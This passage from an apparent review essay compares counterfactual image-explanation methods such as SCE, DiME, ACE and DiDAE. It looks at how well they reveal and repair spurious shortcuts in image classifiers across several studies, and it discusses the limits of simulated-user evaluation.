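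The paper's results fit this objection. On Square, only 8.0 per cent of DiME's queries flipped both networks, yet its gain was 69.1 per cent. Another possible explanation, given in the paper, is that a few good examples are enough to repair a classifier on such simple data. Either way, a high gain doesn't show that most of the explanations were right.

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) supports a weaker version of the argument. When the data contained misleading cues, models trained on plausible counterfactuals were more accurate than models trained on adversarial changes. Models may learn more from visible, sensible changes than from faint patterns, even if they learn something from faint patterns too.

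The gain has also varied greatly between papers. The next table compares three sets of results on Square. The October 2025 results come from Bender and colleagues, who swapped the counterfactual method in their retraining procedure. The table shows their accuracies as gains. The October 2026 results are averages over four runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | June 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
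|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8 ± 38.8% |
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 69.1 ± 3.5% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% | 66.3 ± 7.4% |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 90.6 ± 1.0% |

SCE came first in every run with a gain of about 90 per cent, so its success on Square looks reliable. The size of its lead looks less reliable because the other methods' results varied widely between runs. FastDiME ranged from making the classifier slightly worse to removing three quarters of its errors, and DiME ranged from no gain to a gain of more than two thirds. ACE's spread would fit two runs with no gain and two with gains of about 78 per cent.

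A difference in shortcut strength probably doesn't explain the change between the last two columns. Cue and label matched in 98 per cent of the 2026 training images, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.96 between two balanced yes-or-no variables. Other settings must have mattered. A single run of one configuration is also weak evidence that a rival method fails.

The results with the copyright tag also changed. In June 2025, SCE's gain was almost twice ACE's. In October, retraining raised accuracy to 79.6 per cent with SCE and 79.4 with ACE, while DiME and FastDiME reached only 62.1 and 60.6. On the slides, SCE reached 78.7 per cent, while ACE left accuracy at 55.3 and DiME and FastDiME lowered it.

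SCE lost its lead on the blond-hair task in 2026, with a gain of 23.4 per cent in a single run against an average of 35.5 per cent for the team's new method, DiDAE. DiDAE uses no gradients; it moves an image's code along one learned direction, such as hair colour, and a diffusion model draws the result. Although only 58.9 per cent of DiDAE's queries flipped both networks, far fewer than with SCE, it was better for retraining. It was also about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on Square, where SCE needed roughly 50 seconds per counterfactual.

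### Repairs on natural shortcuts

Planted shortcuts are usually simple, and a method that finds a copyright tag may miss a cue that is hard to separate from the features that determine the right answer. The October 2025 study included a natural case from toxicology, distinguishing two stages of ovarian follicles. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but later follicles are also usually larger, and the original classifier relied on size. SCE's counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before retraining and the cells afterwards. Average accuracy over the four combinations of stage and size rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for the best competing repair method.

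*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of repairing classifiers and found retraining on counterfactuals the most consistently effective. Delzer and Bender also warn that choosing between models becomes unreliable when the validation data contain only a few images without the shortcut. Bender also co-wrote the counterfactual method, so the study isn't independent confirmation.

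*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) starts with a possible shortcut chosen in advance, the view from which the X-ray was taken, and generates images of the same chest from the other view. At the strongest bias setting, its measure of the classifier's reliance on the view was 0.593 without any correction and 0.115 after training with these images. Neither duplicating rare cases nor applying ordinary image distortions kept reliance that low across all the bias settings. This supports training with counterfactual images to reduce reliance on a known shortcut, but it can't show whether a gradient search would have identified the view as the problem.

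### Finding one cue among thousands

In another test with a planted shortcut, Bender and colleagues examined whether DiDAE could find the shortcut without guidance on where to look. They trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats using photographs in which a water jet revealed the correct label. The method could change an image along any of 6,144 directions, which an earlier network had learned from other data.

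A flip counted as confirmed only if the finished picture changed the real classifier's prediction and a second encoding showed that the intended feature had moved. The water jet had the most confirmed flips, with 92. Testing only the codes would have made another direction look like a major cue, since it had 309 flips, the second-highest total, but only 4 passed the full check.

*CPathOGen* (2026), which makes artificial tissue images for testing pathology models, has a similar safeguard. It uses an image only if the requested change can be recovered from that image. Both checks work without a planted shortcut and would catch cases where the decoded image doesn't show the change specified by the search.

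### Disagreement about the right answer

A planted shortcut test assumes that a counterfactual should show what the classifier uses, even if it is irrelevant to the task. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, instead count sensitivity to a classifier's shortcuts as a weakness of existing methods. Their method learns, without using the classifier, which features distinguish two sets of images, such as healthy people and patients, and swaps only those. It would produce the same image for a sound classifier and for one that relies on the copyright tag, so it may help someone study a disease but can't show which classifier to trust.

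In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take a position between these two. Like Theobald and colleagues, they object that a gradient search can stop before a digit looks like its new class. They want counterfactuals that lie well within the new class, and found that training on such images can also improve the classifier. On the faces with a tag, however, a counterfactual that convincingly changes the expression would count as reliable by their standard, but would miss the shortcut by Bender's.

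Even an obvious fault is hard to interpret when no known answer has been planted in the data. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE put dark patches on some women's chins when making them look older, and attributes the patches to a correlation between age and beards among the men in the data. As with make-up on smiling faces, the patches are an error if they come from the generator but a correct explanation if they come from the classifier. The paper also reports that ACE's results on ImageNet photographs were visually indistinguishable from those of its own method.

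### The simulated user and real people

Bender and colleagues defend the simulated user by arguing that people may prefer the explanations they expect. This is a reasonable concern, and their test is easy to repeat. But the simulated user only has to label each picture, which doesn't require noticing what changed or working out why the classifier responded. Someone could answer "still smiling" a thousand times, and so repair the classifier, without discovering the tag. The simulated user also depends on data without the shortcut, which a hospital with a biased classifier may not have.

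In October 2025, the team had a person label the images on Square, with a correlation of 0.6. One round of retraining improved the classifier, though less than with the oracle. Random labels reduced it to guessing, so the improvement depended on the person's answers, not just on having more images. Members of the 2026 team tried a harder task. They looked at a collage of changes along one direction and decided whether that direction was a shortcut. On Square, this worked as well as the oracle (a gain of 80.1 per cent, against 79.2). On blond hair, the gain was 20.9 per cent, against 32.7 with the oracle. The team members had designed the method, so outsiders might do worse.

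Recent studies with outside participants haven't filled the gap. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) included counterfactuals in a 24-person study of bird recognition, but they were mock-ups instead of images from a real search, and all the participants had academic or research affiliations. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves for future work the question of whether clinicians find its images useful. The *Space Invaders* and OCTET studies asked people to find a known flaw, but neither compared diffusion methods.

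The 2026 paper calls for a blinded study of unselected counterfactuals from every method. Faces with a planted tag would suit such a study. Participants could look at pairs from ACE, DiME or SCE without knowing which method made them, and name the feature the classifier relies on. A control group could look at pairs from a classifier trained without the tag, to measure how often people suspect a shortcut that isn't there.
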